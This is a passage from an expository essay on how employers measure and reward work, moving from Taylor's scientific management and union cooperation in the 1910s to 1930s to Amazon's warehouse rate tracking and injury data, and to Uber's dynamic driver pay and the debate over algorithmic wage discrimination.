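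Drury knew of no other published case of scientific management under a collective agreement. He thought unions could easily bargain over the day rate and the bonus percentage, but that setting the tasks jointly would be harder and less necessary. The men at Watertown, however, were fighting about the tasks.

### Taylor's proposals of 1914

In April 1914 the commission put Wilson's question to Taylor again, asking who should decide if a worker and a manager still honestly disagreed after investigating. This time he suggested an independent tribunal and said he looked forward to the federal government providing one. Nyland (1998), in *Taylorism and the Mutual-Gains Strategy*, thinks Taylor may have got the idea from Australia's system of compulsory arbitration.

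That autumn, in his last public address on labour, Taylor answered the charge that employers could misuse his methods. He said that a sensible company "would be delighted to have the union appoint an expert" and would pay the expert's wages.

Either proposal would have given Hendry more than he had at Watertown. A union's expert could have questioned which man Merrick timed and how much rest he allowed, and a tribunal could have ruled on the result. But Taylor wanted unions to accept "a standard that is over all of us", which the expert and the tribunal would presumably help to find, and he did not offer to bargain over it. Hoxie's team was about to show that time study involved too much judgement to produce such a standard, so a tribunal would have had to choose between defensible ones.

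Nyland nevertheless judges that all but one of the union witnesses who testified after Taylor were willing to explore an understanding. The secretary-treasurer of the American Federation of Labor's metal trades department said that much of the opposition "would have melted away" if the engineers had explained themselves and sought the unions' cooperation. In September Samuel Gompers, the federation's president, wrote to Hoxie that the great obstacle was employers' refusal to recognise unions.

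Historians disagree about how far Taylor had moved toward accepting unions. Milton Nadworny, in *Scientific Management and the Unions 1900–1932* (1955), argued that Taylor never accepted collective bargaining and that his system had no place for unions. Nadworny relied on Taylor's private papers, his last address and Hoxie's report. On this view, the engineers who later worked with unions were breaking with Taylor.

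Nyland reread the papers and the address. He agrees that Taylor never softened his opposition to compulsory union membership and never accepted that bargaining should settle every question. But he says Nadworny left out the parts of the address in which Taylor offered to pay for the unions' expert and welcomed unions that accepted higher output. He rejects Hoxie's report as biased and points out that some engineers who worked with unions, such as Sanford Thompson, had been Taylor's colleagues for decades.

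The two historians therefore agree on much of what Taylor said. They differ on whether he can be said to have accepted unions if he would work only with those that already shared his aims. Taylor set that condition in the address, saying that unions would have to educate their members "before we can cooperate with them". Nyland has shown that Taylor changed his mind about who might check the engineers, but Nadworny's reading holds up better on bargaining. Nyland calls Taylor's position somewhat ambiguous, which is hard to reconcile with his conclusion that Taylor's response was "uncompromisingly democratic". Taylor died in March 1915, before any employer had tried either proposal.

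### The Taylor Society and the garment trades

Taylor's closest followers had founded what was later called the Taylor Society to develop his ideas. In April 1914, with Taylor present, its members agreed that union hostility was one of their big problems. The engineer Morris Cooke, who had helped Taylor write *The Principles of Scientific Management*, told them they had a duty to learn what labour wanted. By 1920 Cooke and Gompers were editing a volume together that called on unions, technicians and employers to attack waste.

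Unions changed their position too, and within a few years of Taylor's death they had largely stopped opposing his ideas and were asking for a say in what counted as a fair day's work, according to American Heritage's *Frederick Winslow Taylor*. Nelson accepts that the engineers' endorsement of collective bargaining removed a major source of misunderstanding but calls its practical importance unclear. Most of the evidence that it mattered in workplaces comes from the garment trades.

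In New York, agreements called the Protocols of Peace governed relations between garment manufacturers and their workers. Louis Brandeis, the shippers' lawyer in the railroad case, was the arbitrator of the joint board that ran them. In 1915 he persuaded the manufacturers of waists (blouses) and the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union to appoint Robert Valentine, who had recently been on Hoxie's team, as the impartial director of a Board of Protocol Standards. The two sides asked the board to study how the shops worked and recommend methods that would raise efficiency and protect jobs. Valentine lacked the technical knowledge for this, so he brought in Sanford Thompson.

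Observers working for this board answered to both the union and the employers, unlike the observers at Watertown. But the board could only make recommendations, and it had little time to prove itself before a lockout and strike in the cloak trade, where the protocols had begun, brought down the system in 1916.

Joint control went furthest in men's clothing, where Sidney Hillman led the Amalgamated Clothing Workers. The union helped set rates, with technical help from the Taylor Society. It also had a say in choosing foremen, negotiated over new machinery, helped plan new lines of clothing and lent money to weak firms. William Leiserson worked with Hillman but belonged to a group of Wisconsin economists who thought unions should keep to pay, conditions, job security and fair procedure, a limit Hillman rejected.

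In Cleveland, unions and employers jointly controlled a Board of Referees. Cooke, a member, had the final decision in disputes over production standards. A worker there could take a complaint beyond both the employer and the union, which the molders under Van Alstyne's agreement could not do.

Nyland makes the strongest case for these arrangements but gives no figures for output, pay or employment in any of them. The unions campaigned for joint management again in the late 1930s, which suggests that they had benefited from it in the 1920s. However, the campaign is better evidence of what union leaders thought than of what sewing-machine operators thought. A union that has lent money to a struggling firm also has a reason to want its labour costs down, and its members may not share that interest.

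### Twenty-four looms in Salem

Union members did split with their leaders at a cotton mill. New England's mills were in trouble throughout the 1920s. The Amoskeag company, the largest employer in Manchester, New Hampshire, lost money more often than it made a profit after 1921 and closed in 1935, according to a study by the WPA (1939), a New Deal agency. To cut costs, mills gave each weaver more looms to tend, which workers called the "stretch-out". Frances Perkins, Secretary of Labor from 1933, recalled in an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006) that weavers had long resented this. They measured their output by the loom, and their pay did not depend on how many looms they tended.

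The Naumkeag Steam Cotton Company of Salem, Massachusetts, owned the Pequot Mills, which made sheets and pillowcases. In the late 1920s the company and its union, a local of the United Textile Workers, began researching workloads together, with an engineer both sides had accepted. *Union-management cooperation in the "stretch-out"* (Nyman and Smith, 1934) describes the experiment. Cooke had been recommending something similar. *Research for What* (Lowell, 1928) reports his August 1927 proposal that unions write joint research committees into their agreements with employers. He also wanted a national labour research agency, funded by a levy of two cents a year on each union member, because a committee can't dispute engineers' figures it doesn't understand.

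*Naumkeag Steam Cotton Company* (Edwards 2022) describes how the union's part in setting the standards ended. In 1932 the company cut pay by 10 per cent and announced that it would dismiss women who married and women whose husbands also worked in the mill. The union proposed instead that all married women work only three weeks a month. In May 1933 the managers planned to raise the load from 20 looms to 24 and cut 150 jobs, mainly those of married women. More than 1,800 people walked out.

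Five weavers running 24 looms each do the work of six running 20. If pay had stayed where the 1932 cut left it, a weaver would have earned a quarter less per loom than before the cut. During the Depression, a weaver who lost her job had little hope of finding another.

Joseph Fecteau, the local union president, urged the strikers to return while he negotiated. They voted against it several times. Some suspected that the union had numbered the ballots so that it could blacklist dissenters, though Fecteau said the numbers only showed which departments were willing to go back. During the strike somebody shot him in his home. The company eventually met the strikers' demands.

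Joint research did not cause the pay cut or the policy on married women, and both would have made even an agreed workload hard to defend. But the earlier cooperation had not convinced the weavers that their union would protect them. The company employed more than 900 married women, and the union's counter-proposal of 1932 had put the whole burden of saving money on them. Because union officials shared control, they also shared responsibility for unpopular decisions, and many of the people affected evidently did not feel represented by them.

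### Design, union strength and the state of trade

Jacoby (1983), in *Union-Management Cooperation in the United States*, found that cooperation in the 1920s spread only to industries in which the market for union-made goods was declining. Employers who already paid union wages and were losing orders to non-union rivals had a reason to ask the union for help, and the union had a reason to give it. The Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, which started joint shop committees on methods, waste, safety and scheduling in 1924, became more competitive, and several other railroads copied it.

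Some protection from competition did help. The Russell Sage Foundation contrasted plans limited to one company with the arrangements in the women's garment trade, which could cover the whole industry. When every competitor works to the same standards, no firm can win orders by tightening its own, but that protection doesn't extend beyond the union's membership.

When trade collapsed after 1929, employers abandoned most of the experiments in cooperation for policies they thought would help their firms survive. Cooperation had offered both sides a share of the gains, and there was now much less to share. Prosperity could harm cooperation just as much. In the late 1940s, when American industry had hardly any foreign rivals, employers campaigned for the "right to manage", and by 1949 joint management was rare. Nyland concludes that cooperation does best under moderate economic pressure.

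Union strength also mattered. Cooke came to believe that most employers would never consider sharing control unless an independent union pressed them. The manufacturer Henry Dennison disagreed. He had set up a union inside his own company that, by Nyland's account, gave workers a large part in decisions and benefited both sides. In December 1928, Cooke attacked company unions in his presidential address to the Taylor Society, and Dennison stormed out. The next year the society postponed its annual conference in support of unionists striking against the Bedaux system. Dennison's firm suggests that joint control can work without an independent union, but there it depended on an unusual employer who wanted it to succeed.

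General Motors is a partial test of what happens when a union is strong and the employer does not need its help. In 1940 the company and the United Auto Workers hired George Taylor of the Wharton School as their umpire. He had been the permanent arbitrator in Philadelphia's hosiery industry, where his rulings covered many aspects of how firms were run. General Motors wanted a narrower arrangement. It accepted an umpire and a formal grievance procedure, which let workers appeal, but rejected joint management with the union. Much of American industry followed.

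These cases do not separate the effect of good procedures from the effect of the unions that won them. An experiment might, and the OECD has recently run one on consultation with workers. Workers seem to have valued the right to object before and after a standard took effect, and a decision by someone the employer did not control. Every trade that had both also had a union strong enough to demand them. Employers rarely offered such rights unprompted, and when they no longer needed the union's help, most took back what they could.

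## Amazon warehouses and the measured pace of work

Amazon employed 39 per cent of American warehouse workers in 2024, according to *Failure to Deliver* (2025), a report by the Strategic Organizing Center, a campaign group backed by three unions. Like the Watertown Arsenal, the company decides on its own how fast its workers should work, but it times them all day with barcode scanners. Its software calculates each worker's speed, compares people doing the same job and flags the slowest for discipline. Serious injuries are about twice as common in its warehouses as in other companies'. Amazon's analysts, a Senate committee and a judge in Washington State have disagreed about whether the pace is to blame.

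### From a scan to a warning

Workers scan their badges to log in at the start of a shift. Goods, shelves and containers also have barcodes, and a picker, who collects the items customers have ordered, scans the container, the shelf and the item each time. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), a study of Amazon workers, describes how software uses these scans to measure the pace of work. The main measure is the "rate", the number of items handled per hour. Another is "takt time", the average number of seconds between scans.

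Most of the detail on how Amazon uses these numbers comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of Amazon, chaired the committee, and his staff wrote the report. They interviewed 135 workers who had answered a call for stories, so the interviews can't show what is typical. The 285 documents from Amazon are better evidence, though the company chose which ones to provide.

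Workers told the committee about expected rates as high as 350 items an hour for shelving goods, 450 for picking and 600 for sealing small packages. At 600 an hour, a worker repeats the same movements every six seconds, or 5,400 times in a ten-hour shift with an hour's break. One packer had a card that listed a time in seconds for each step of packing a box, 37 seconds in all, much like one of Taylor's instruction cards. Her expected rate of 80 boxes an hour allowed 45 seconds a box, which left eight seconds for anything not on the card.

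The software also logs gaps between scans. In 2020 Amazon counted "time off task" once a worker had gone five minutes without a scan. It has since loosened the definition. Amazon told the committee in 2024 that it counts "unknown idle time" when a worker has been inactive or logged off for a total of 30 minutes without a valid reason, and treats it as time off task after an hour.

Managers still count these minutes. On 22 December 2023 a worker at a warehouse in DuPont, Washington, had 48 idle minutes between 7.30 and 12.10, which the worker said were trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back and issued a written warning for the remaining 34. Another five minutes for using the toilet would have brought the total below 30. Taylor's observers guessed at an allowance for such needs before they set a standard, but this manager decided on one afterwards, for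 one person.

Each week Amazon ranks entry-level workers by speed against others who do the same job in the same building, and it may discipline the slowest 5 per cent. Workers are exempt for their first 160 hours. In 2020 Amazon could discipline these workers only if their rate was also half the expected rate or less, but the committee could not find out whether that condition still applied. Repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though Amazon says that few people lose their jobs this way.

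This may partly explain why Amazon and its workers disagree about whether it has quotas. Amazon says it has no fixed ones, and under the 2020 rule a worker slightly below the posted rate would not have received an automatic warning. But workers described rates written on whiteboards and shown on their screens. Some low-level managers also had to find the slowest people every shift and coach them. In one example, a program prompted the manager to check that a worker knew the goals of 250 items an hour and 12 seconds between scans, which in practice amounted to a quota.

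In its December 2024 reply to the committee, Amazon wrote that it bases its expectations on what the team at a site accomplishes each week, adjusted for factors such as the season. This protects workers from standards that hardly anyone can meet, like those Hoxie's team had seen some time-study men set. But if the whole team speeds up, the expectation rises with it. Ranking has a similar effect, since there will always be a slowest 5 per cent. According to the committee, working faster than the rate brings no bonus or promotion, so the main incentive to work fast is to avoid getting into trouble.

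Some workstations also have games in which a worker advances by working faster. An internal auditing program recorded a 20 per cent rise in players' productivity over time, although people who enjoy working fast may be more likely to play. Amazon says the games are voluntary and not meant to speed anyone up.

### How workers bend the numbers

Cheon and Erickson's fieldwork dates from 2020 to 2022. Cheon spent a year reading two Reddit forums and a Discord channel run by warehouse workers, usually for two or three hours a week, and then read them for at least twenty hours a week during two periods of about two months. She also interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states, for 81 minutes on average. She did not observe anyone at work, and people who discuss their jobs online probably take more interest in the metrics than their colleagues do. The study is good evidence of how workers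 can affect their metrics, but it does not show how many do so.

Several interviewees had to work out for themselves how the tracking worked. Only certain jobs, mainly receiving, stowing, picking and packing, produce scans. Someone who trains new workers appears idle until she enters a code by hand. Scanners also log people out unexpectedly, and a stopped conveyor belt can lower a worker's rate. When the record is wrong, the worker has to explain the gap to a manager, who can clear it or give a warning. Two interviewees said it helped to be on good terms with management. The person who reviews the data is the worker's boss, as it was when Hendry appealed against his 40 minutes at Watertown.

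The interviewees also described tricks for improving their numbers:

- A picker whose next items are far apart logs out for five minutes. The software gives the route to somebody else, and when he logs back in he will probably get a better one.
- A worker with a printer on her cart prints the barcodes for a shelf and an item and scans both on the spot, without walking to the shelf.
- A stower with ten copies of a book scans the book and the shelf ten times in a row, then puts all ten books away together.
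- Before a break, a picker gets two items ready for their final scan. He scans one as the break starts and the other when he returns, which gives him a little longer.
- A worker who needs the toilet asks a friend at the next station to scan an item for her while she is gone.

One of these tricks, putting ten books away together, is a better method, like those Mathewson's pieceworkers discovered and hid, and it does no harm if the stower counts correctly. Logging out to avoid a long route, however, only passes the route to a colleague.

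Amazon's workers try to look faster than they are, unlike the men in Roy's machine shop, who tried to look slower. Both are sensible responses to the rules, since Amazon pays by the hour, has no piece rate to cut and disciplines slow workers. But if the company bases its expectations on the team's recorded speed, each trick that makes a worker look faster also makes the next target a little harder for everyone.

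Cheon and Erickson connect the tricks with Burawoy's idea that workers who play at beating the rate are also consenting to it, and they note that most of the tricks suit management's interest in high rates. They found little collective resistance. Most workstations isolate people, the pace leaves little time to talk, and workers learn about the system mostly from online forums. Such a workforce would find it hard to agree on a daily limit, as the tyre builders did, or to enforce one.

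### What happens to effort that nobody measures

Amazon also counts mistakes, such as scanning the wrong item, but no scan records how carefully a worker lifts a box. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked what happens in jobs like this, where an employer can reward one part of the work but cannot see another.

In a simplified version, a worker divides her effort between speed, *s*, and care, *c*. Each unit of speed gains her *b* in pay or job security. Each unit of care is worth *v* to her because she does not want to get hurt. Both are tiring, and the total strain is ½*s*² + ½*c*² + *ksc*. The number *k*, between 0 and 1, measures how much working fast adds to the strain of being careful.

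She chooses the levels at which one more unit of either would cost her as much as it brings in:

*b* = *s* + *kc*  and  *v* = *c* + *ks*

Solving the two equations gives:

*s* = (*b* − *kv*) / (1 − *k*²)  and  *c* = (*v* − *kb*) / (1 − *k*²)

The reward for speed, *b*, has a minus sign in the second formula, so raising it always lowers care. With *v* = 10 and *k* = 0.5, the results are:

| Reward for speed (*b*) | Speed (*s*) | Care (*c*) |
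|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 14 | 12 | 4 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

The worker values her own safety equally in all three rows. She takes less care because speed has become worth more to her.

The model also indicates how strong the reward should be. Suppose a unit of speed is worth *p* to the employer, and a unit of care saves him *q* in injury costs. Each extra unit of speed costs *k* units of care, so the reward that is best for the two of them together is *b* = *p* − *kq*. If *p* is 20 and *q* is 12, this comes to 14, the middle row of the table. An employer who ignores injuries sets *q* at zero, offers 20 and gets no care at all. Even if he can measure speed perfectly, he should reward it less than it is worth to him. (In Holmström and Milgrom's own model, workers also dislike uncertain pay, which is another reason for a weaker reward.)

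Federal fines do little to raise *q*. The maximum fine for a serious violation was just over $16,000 in 2024, and the fines proposed for more than 50 Amazon violations over two years totaled less than $300,000. Injuries also cost employers money in other ways, including compensation and lost staff, so *q* is not zero.

The conclusion depends on *k* being above zero. If the careful way of doing a job is also the quickest, rewarding speed does not make workers less careful. Workers told the committee that they could not meet the required rate while lifting the way the training videos showed, which suggests that speed and care do compete. Adjustable workstations, which Amazon has installed at some sites, and software that directs workers to shelves between thigh and shoulder height should make them compete less.

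The model also leaves out the danger of repetition. More than half of Amazon's recorded injuries are strains and sprains of muscles and joints, which repetition alone can cause. A picker lifts thousands of items in a shift, so even one who lifts every item correctly can be injured.

### The injury record

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, requires employers to report injuries that lead to time off, lighter duties or medical treatment beyond first aid. The Senate committee used these reports to calculate Amazon's injury rate and compared it with the official average for large warehouses, the comparison Amazon prefers.

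| Year | Amazon warehouses: injuries per 100 full-time workers | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.6 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Amazon's rate fell by 28 per cent from 2019 to 2023, as the company points out, but 2019 was an unusually bad year, in which the rate was 24 per cent higher than in 2017. Measured from 2017, the fall is about 10 per cent.

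The comparison with large warehouses makes Amazon look better, because nearly 80 per cent of the people in the right-hand column worked for Amazon in 2023. The Strategic Organizing Center left Amazon out of the average and found 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in Amazon's warehouses in 2024, against 3.0 in all others. Amazon reasonably objects to comparing its warehouses, which average 1,400 employees, with much smaller ones, but other companies had only 87 warehouses of that size in 2023, so there is no really good comparison. Amazon did better in the government's courier category, with 6.3 injuries against an industry average of 9.7, but its figure probably leaves out most of its delivery drivers, who work for contractors.

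The mix of recorded injuries has changed too. Across all of Amazon's American warehouses and delivery sites, injuries that kept people off work fell from 2.6 per 100 workers in 2020 to 1.2 in 2024, while injuries that put people on lighter duties rose from 3.3 to 4.5. The combined rate barely changed, from 5.9 to 5.7. Either the injuries became less severe or Amazon got better at finding light work for injured people, and the totals cannot show which.

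Recording practices could also distort the comparison. An Amazon spokesperson told The Nation (2024) that competitors use different reporting codes and that this makes the industry average inaccurate. The committee suspected that Amazon's first-aid clinics were keeping some injuries off the record. Amazon says an OSHA investigation found only small clerical errors.

Serious injuries also rise around sales events. Amazon recorded 1,032 in the week of Prime Day in July 2024, up from 770 the week before. These counts aren't adjusted for hours worked, so longer hours and extra staff must explain part of the increase.

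Amazon argues that the pace of work can't be causing injuries because injuries have fallen while deliveries have become faster. But it also says it speeds up delivery by storing goods closer to customers, not by pushing people harder. If so, delivery times are a poor measure of how fast people work, and the trend does not show whether working faster causes more injuries.

In March 2026 Amazon reported that its American warehouse injury rate had fallen by 16 per cent in 2025, although the rate of injuries causing time off had not changed. That would put the overall rate at a little over 5 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.7 in other companies' warehouses in 2024. The difference is too large and has lasted too long to be chance, but it could have several causes, including the kind of goods handled, the use of robots, the way injuries are recorded and the pace of work.

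### Amazon's studies of pace and injury

Amazon can track each worker's speed and injuries, so its own analyses come closer to answering the question. In early 2020, at the start of the pandemic, its total injury rate fell to 40 per cent below the 2019 level. To explain the fall, a team called Project Soteria examined 42 possible causes using 28 weeks of data on 423,000 employees. It found that injuries rose with the number of items workers handled per hour. In some warehouses, a worker's injury risk doubled after a first warning for slowness. The team also credited part of the fall to Amazon's decision in March 2020 to stop disciplining people for working too slowly.

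The team recommended keeping the pause in speed discipline and offering more flexible time off. Amazon's leaders asked instead for ideas that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". In October 2020 the company resumed speed discipline for the slowest 3 per cent of workers, and it later raised the share back to 5 per cent.

Soteria's evidence has a serious weakness, because many other things changed in the same weeks. Amazon had stopped monitoring rates and offered unlimited unpaid leave, so people with sore backs could stay at home. An injury may also come before a warning, if pain has already slowed the worker down.

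In 2022 Amazon asked a group of its economists and engineers, called Core AI, to check Soteria's work. Core AI found that faster workers had fewer injuries and suggested that some people were simply more "frail". It acknowledged two gaps in its data that could explain this result. It could not follow workers over time, so it could not tell whether slowness led to injury or injury led to slowness. It also had no data on the rates workers were expected to meet. Core AI and Soteria could both be right if warehouses with high targets have more injuries and the fittest people in each warehouse are the fastest. The policy question is how targets affect injuries, which Core AI could not test.

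Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, studied the strain on pickers' backs. It proposed a limit of 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, when the average was 2,398 and some sites went above 3,000. The project estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1 per cent. Going from the average to the limit would reduce picks by the same percentage, so the estimate appears to be based on the assumption that injuries fall in proportion to repetitions. The project also reported that each extra 100 items raises the risk by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent. At that rate, the limit would reduce the average picker's risk by only 3 or 4 per cent.

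Amazon tested software that made fast workers take breaks, but dropped the idea after concluding that it could not enforce the limit. The trial was too small to measure injuries, a problem already noted in the project's own report, so it provides no evidence that slower work would fail to reduce them.

The most direct evidence comes from a trial of job rotation at a Washington warehouse between April and June 2021. Pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job, and their muscle and joint injuries halved. Their speed fell at first from 300 items an hour to 260, but ended higher than before. The trial was short and covered only one warehouse, and no comparison group is mentioned, but it suggests that at least some injuries can be avoided with little loss of speed. The committee found no sign that Amazon had made the programme permanent, though Amazon says it does rotate jobs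 in some form.

Washington State cited Amazon four times in 2021 and 2022 for unsafe conditions. A judge heard six weeks of evidence, including evidence on Soteria and its critics, and cancelled the citations in July 2024, ruling that the state had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon won a first appeal, and the state said it planned another. The ruling counts against treating Soteria as proof, but the state had the burden of proof, so Amazon did not have to show that the pace was safe.

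In December 2024, Amazon and OSHA settled several ergonomics cases shortly before trial. The Department of Labor said the settlement requires the company to assess ergonomic risks across its sites. Wiessner (2024) reported for Reuters that the settlement did not affect a separate investigation by federal prosecutors in New York into whether Amazon had concealed injuries.

### State laws on warehouse quotas

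California passed the first law on warehouse quotas in September 2021, and it took effect the following January. According to the law firm Shouse Law Group, large warehouses must tell workers what their quotas are and what happens if they miss them. An employer may not fire anyone for missing a quota that interferes with toilet or rest breaks, or discipline anyone for following health and safety law. When the governor signed the law, the Butler Eagle's *California 1st to set quota limits for retailers like Amazon* reported that workers could sue to suspend unsafe quotas.

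New York's law took effect in June 2023. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Warehouse Worker Protection Act Requires Covered Employers to Disclose Quotas* (2023). Current and former workers can obtain data on their speed. An employer may not punish someone solely for missing a quota that it never disclosed or that leaves no time for proper breaks (Insurance Journal, *New York Law Protecting Warehouse Workers From ‘Unreasonable Quotas’ Goes Into Effect*, 2023). Minnesota, Washington and Oregon passed similar laws in 2023 and 2024.

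The later laws pay more attention to injuries. New York's added requirement for injury reduction programmes came into force on 1 June 2025. Khafagy (2025), in *New Labor Laws Bring Safety Protections to NYS Warehouse and Retail Workers*, quoted the president of the Amazon Labor Union as saying that enforcement would be critical. Connecticut followed in March 2026 with a law that requires employers to give workers each quota in writing, together with the penalty for missing it (Bloomberg Law, *Connecticut’s Lamont Signs Bill Limiting Warehouse Worker Quotas*, 2026).

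In June 2024 California fined Amazon nearly $6 million, the largest known penalty so far, for failing to give written notice of quotas at two warehouses. Amazon replied that it had no fixed quotas. A law that requires employers to disclose a numerical quota is hard to apply to a company that disciplines workers by rank. A worker cannot know on Monday what speed will keep her out of the slowest 5 per cent that week, because that depends on how fast everyone else works. An effective law would have to make the company disclose the ranking rule as well as the rate.

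Nobody has yet shown whether these laws reduce injuries. Amazon's improvement in 2025 is a national figure that includes many states without such a law, and the company was also adding robots and redesigning workstations. In the model, telling workers their quota does not weaken the reward for speed and may even strengthen it. Forbidding punishment for missing quotas that leave no time for breaks does weaken it, but only for the worst quotas. Hendry knew his allowance to the minute and complained that it was wrong. A worker in California who thinks her rate is wrong can at least challenge it in court.

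## Ride-hailing and delivery apps that set pay and cut off accounts

Amazon uses its measurements to decide which warehouse workers to discipline, but it pays them by the hour. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber and restaurant delivery companies also let software set the pay for each job, and they can end someone's work by closing their account. Since 2025, several press reports have claimed that these apps learn the lowest pay each worker will accept. Researchers have good evidence that drivers' pay has become less equal and, at least for a time, harder to predict, but much less evidence that companies tailor pay to each driver.

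### From an offer to a closed account

When a passenger requests a ride, Uber's software estimates how long each nearby online driver would take to arrive and picks the match that should allow the most trips overall, which is not always the nearest driver. For a late-night trip near bars, it may favour someone with a long record of such trips and good feedback. According to Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026), drivers in most American cities then see the pay, the estimated time, and the pickup and drop-off points. A driver has a few seconds to accept and can't negotiate the pay.

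After each trip, the passenger rates the driver from one to five stars. Suppose an app averages the last 500 ratings and closes accounts at 4.6 or below. If all other ratings are five stars, a driver's average falls to 4.6 when 50 passengers, or one in ten, give one star. A new driver with 20 ratings reaches 4.6 if two of them are one star. The average does not show whether the driver was rude or the traffic was bad.

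Companies also offer bonuses for completing a set number of trips by a deadline. If a driver has done 37 of the 40 trips needed for a $60 bonus, each of the last three is worth an extra $20, so he will probably take jobs he would have refused earlier in the week. Uber tailors some of these promotions.

The app tracks the driver's location and sometimes prompts him for a selfie to compare with his profile photo. If his signal jumps across the city, the software may flag him for faking his position. Companies can close an account, which they call deactivation, after a flag like this, a complaint or a low rating.

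### Pay that no longer follows the meter

Uber used to pay British drivers by distance and time and keep a fixed share of the fare, first 20 per cent and later 25, so drivers could check the calculation. In February 2023 the company began to replace this formula in London with "dynamic" pricing, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. It also stopped showing drivers what the passenger had paid.

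*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used Uber's own records to measure what happened next. British law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and 258 drivers obtained theirs with help from Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for gig workers. From this data, the Oxford researchers assembled more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. They counted working time in two ways. The first is Uber's, which runs from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. The second comes from an employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld in 2021, and also includes the time a driver spends waiting with the app on.

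| | Year before the change | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour with the app on | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour from accepting to drop-off | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |

The researchers adjusted pay for inflation but did not subtract fuel, insurance and other costs. Most of the fall in hourly pay came from drivers spending a larger share of their time waiting. Dividing pay per hour including waiting by pay per hour on a job suggests that drivers were on a job for about 60 per cent of their time before the change and 53 per cent after it.

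Uber's average cut had not changed, but it now took a larger share of expensive trips. If one passenger pays £10 and another £40, a flat 25 per cent gives Uber £12.50. If Uber instead takes 10 per cent of the first fare and 40 per cent of the second, the two rates still average 25 per cent, but it keeps £17. The researchers estimated that what Uber kept per hour of driving rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70, although the earlier period included much of the pandemic.

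Drivers' hourly earnings also diverged. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more, though the two groups had earned similar amounts before.

To test whether drivers could still judge what a trip would pay, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay for the next year's. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score is worse than guessing the average every time. The model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 on 2022, but the one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023. Part of that drop is probably due to the model, since one trained on 2017 predicted 2023 quite well, scoring 0.79. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024, so pay had settled into a new pattern that drivers could presumably learn.

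The drivers in the study were volunteers, and Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers. The volunteers said Uber had brought in many new drivers, which would lengthen waits under any pay system. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes like this.

### Whether the company learns each driver's price

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, the legal scholar Dubal (2023) named the practice of using detailed data about workers to pay them variable, personalised hourly rates. The paper draws on several years of fieldwork among app workers who were organising.

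Suppose two drivers are equally good, but one will accept any trip that pays at least $10 and the other wants $14. Each has a passenger who will pay $20. A company that can't tell the drivers apart does best by offering both of them $14, which leaves it $12 from the two trips. If it offers $10 instead, only the first accepts, and it keeps $10. That costs it $2, but now it knows which driver will accept $10. From then on it can offer that driver $10 and the other $14, and keep $16. The passengers pay the same, and the first driver earns $4 less per trip than when both were offered $14.

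A driver who sees this coming should refuse the first $10 offer. He gives up a trip that was barely worth taking, but he keeps his price at $14 for as long as the company believes he won't accept less. This is the ratchet effect again, except that he hides the lowest pay he would accept instead of how fast he can work. Taylor looked for a single bonus that would keep nearly all the men in the shop, but an app could repeat his trial on each driver separately.

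Small tests show that drivers get different offers for the same work. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) reported that two brothers who opened their apps in the same room saw nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one brother. More Perfect Union's *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers* describes a larger test. In about 45 minutes, the seven drivers received the same ride offer 46 times, and in 29 cases at least one of them saw a lower price. The average gap was 12 cents. Tailored pay would produce gaps like these, but so would random price experiments, and Uber says it runs A/B tests, which show different versions of a feature to different users.

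The most direct test so far, Kala's *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2026), is preliminary. It studies Uber's 2022 change to its American pay system by comparing places that had switched with places that had not yet switched, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. Average earnings per trip fell, and pay became more personalised. Drivers who rejected fewer offers lost more, which Kala reads as a sign that Uber's software had predicted from their past responses that they would accept lower pay.

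There is another explanation for that last result. When every trip pays by the mile and minute, a driver gains little by being picky. Once pay varies from trip to trip, a picky driver can turn down the bad offers and keep the good ones, so his average pay holds up better even if Uber makes everyone the same offers. Records of completed trips cannot separate the two explanations, because they leave out the offers drivers refused.

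In the British data, by contrast, the drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept slightly more offers. The findings may still be consistent, because Binns and colleagues measured pay by the hour, and someone who accepts nearly everything earns less per trip but also waits less.

The best support for the theory that Uber tailors pay to individual drivers comes from its chief executive, who told investors in February 2024 that the company's focus would be "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". In its 2026 report, Uber promises that it doesn't personalise prices for passengers, but makes no such promise about drivers' pay.

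Len Sherman of Columbia Business School published a study in June 2026 of about 50,000 trips by three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa. He found that the drivers' share of the fare fell from between 80 and 85 cents in the dollar to about 60 around 2019 and then kept falling. Some of the press coverage goes much further than the research. Sellers (2026) wrote in *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* that Sherman's study showed precisely how the software finds the lowest pay a worker will accept, and that the Oxford researchers had confirmed it. Neither Sherman nor the Oxford researchers measured the lowest pay that any worker would accept.

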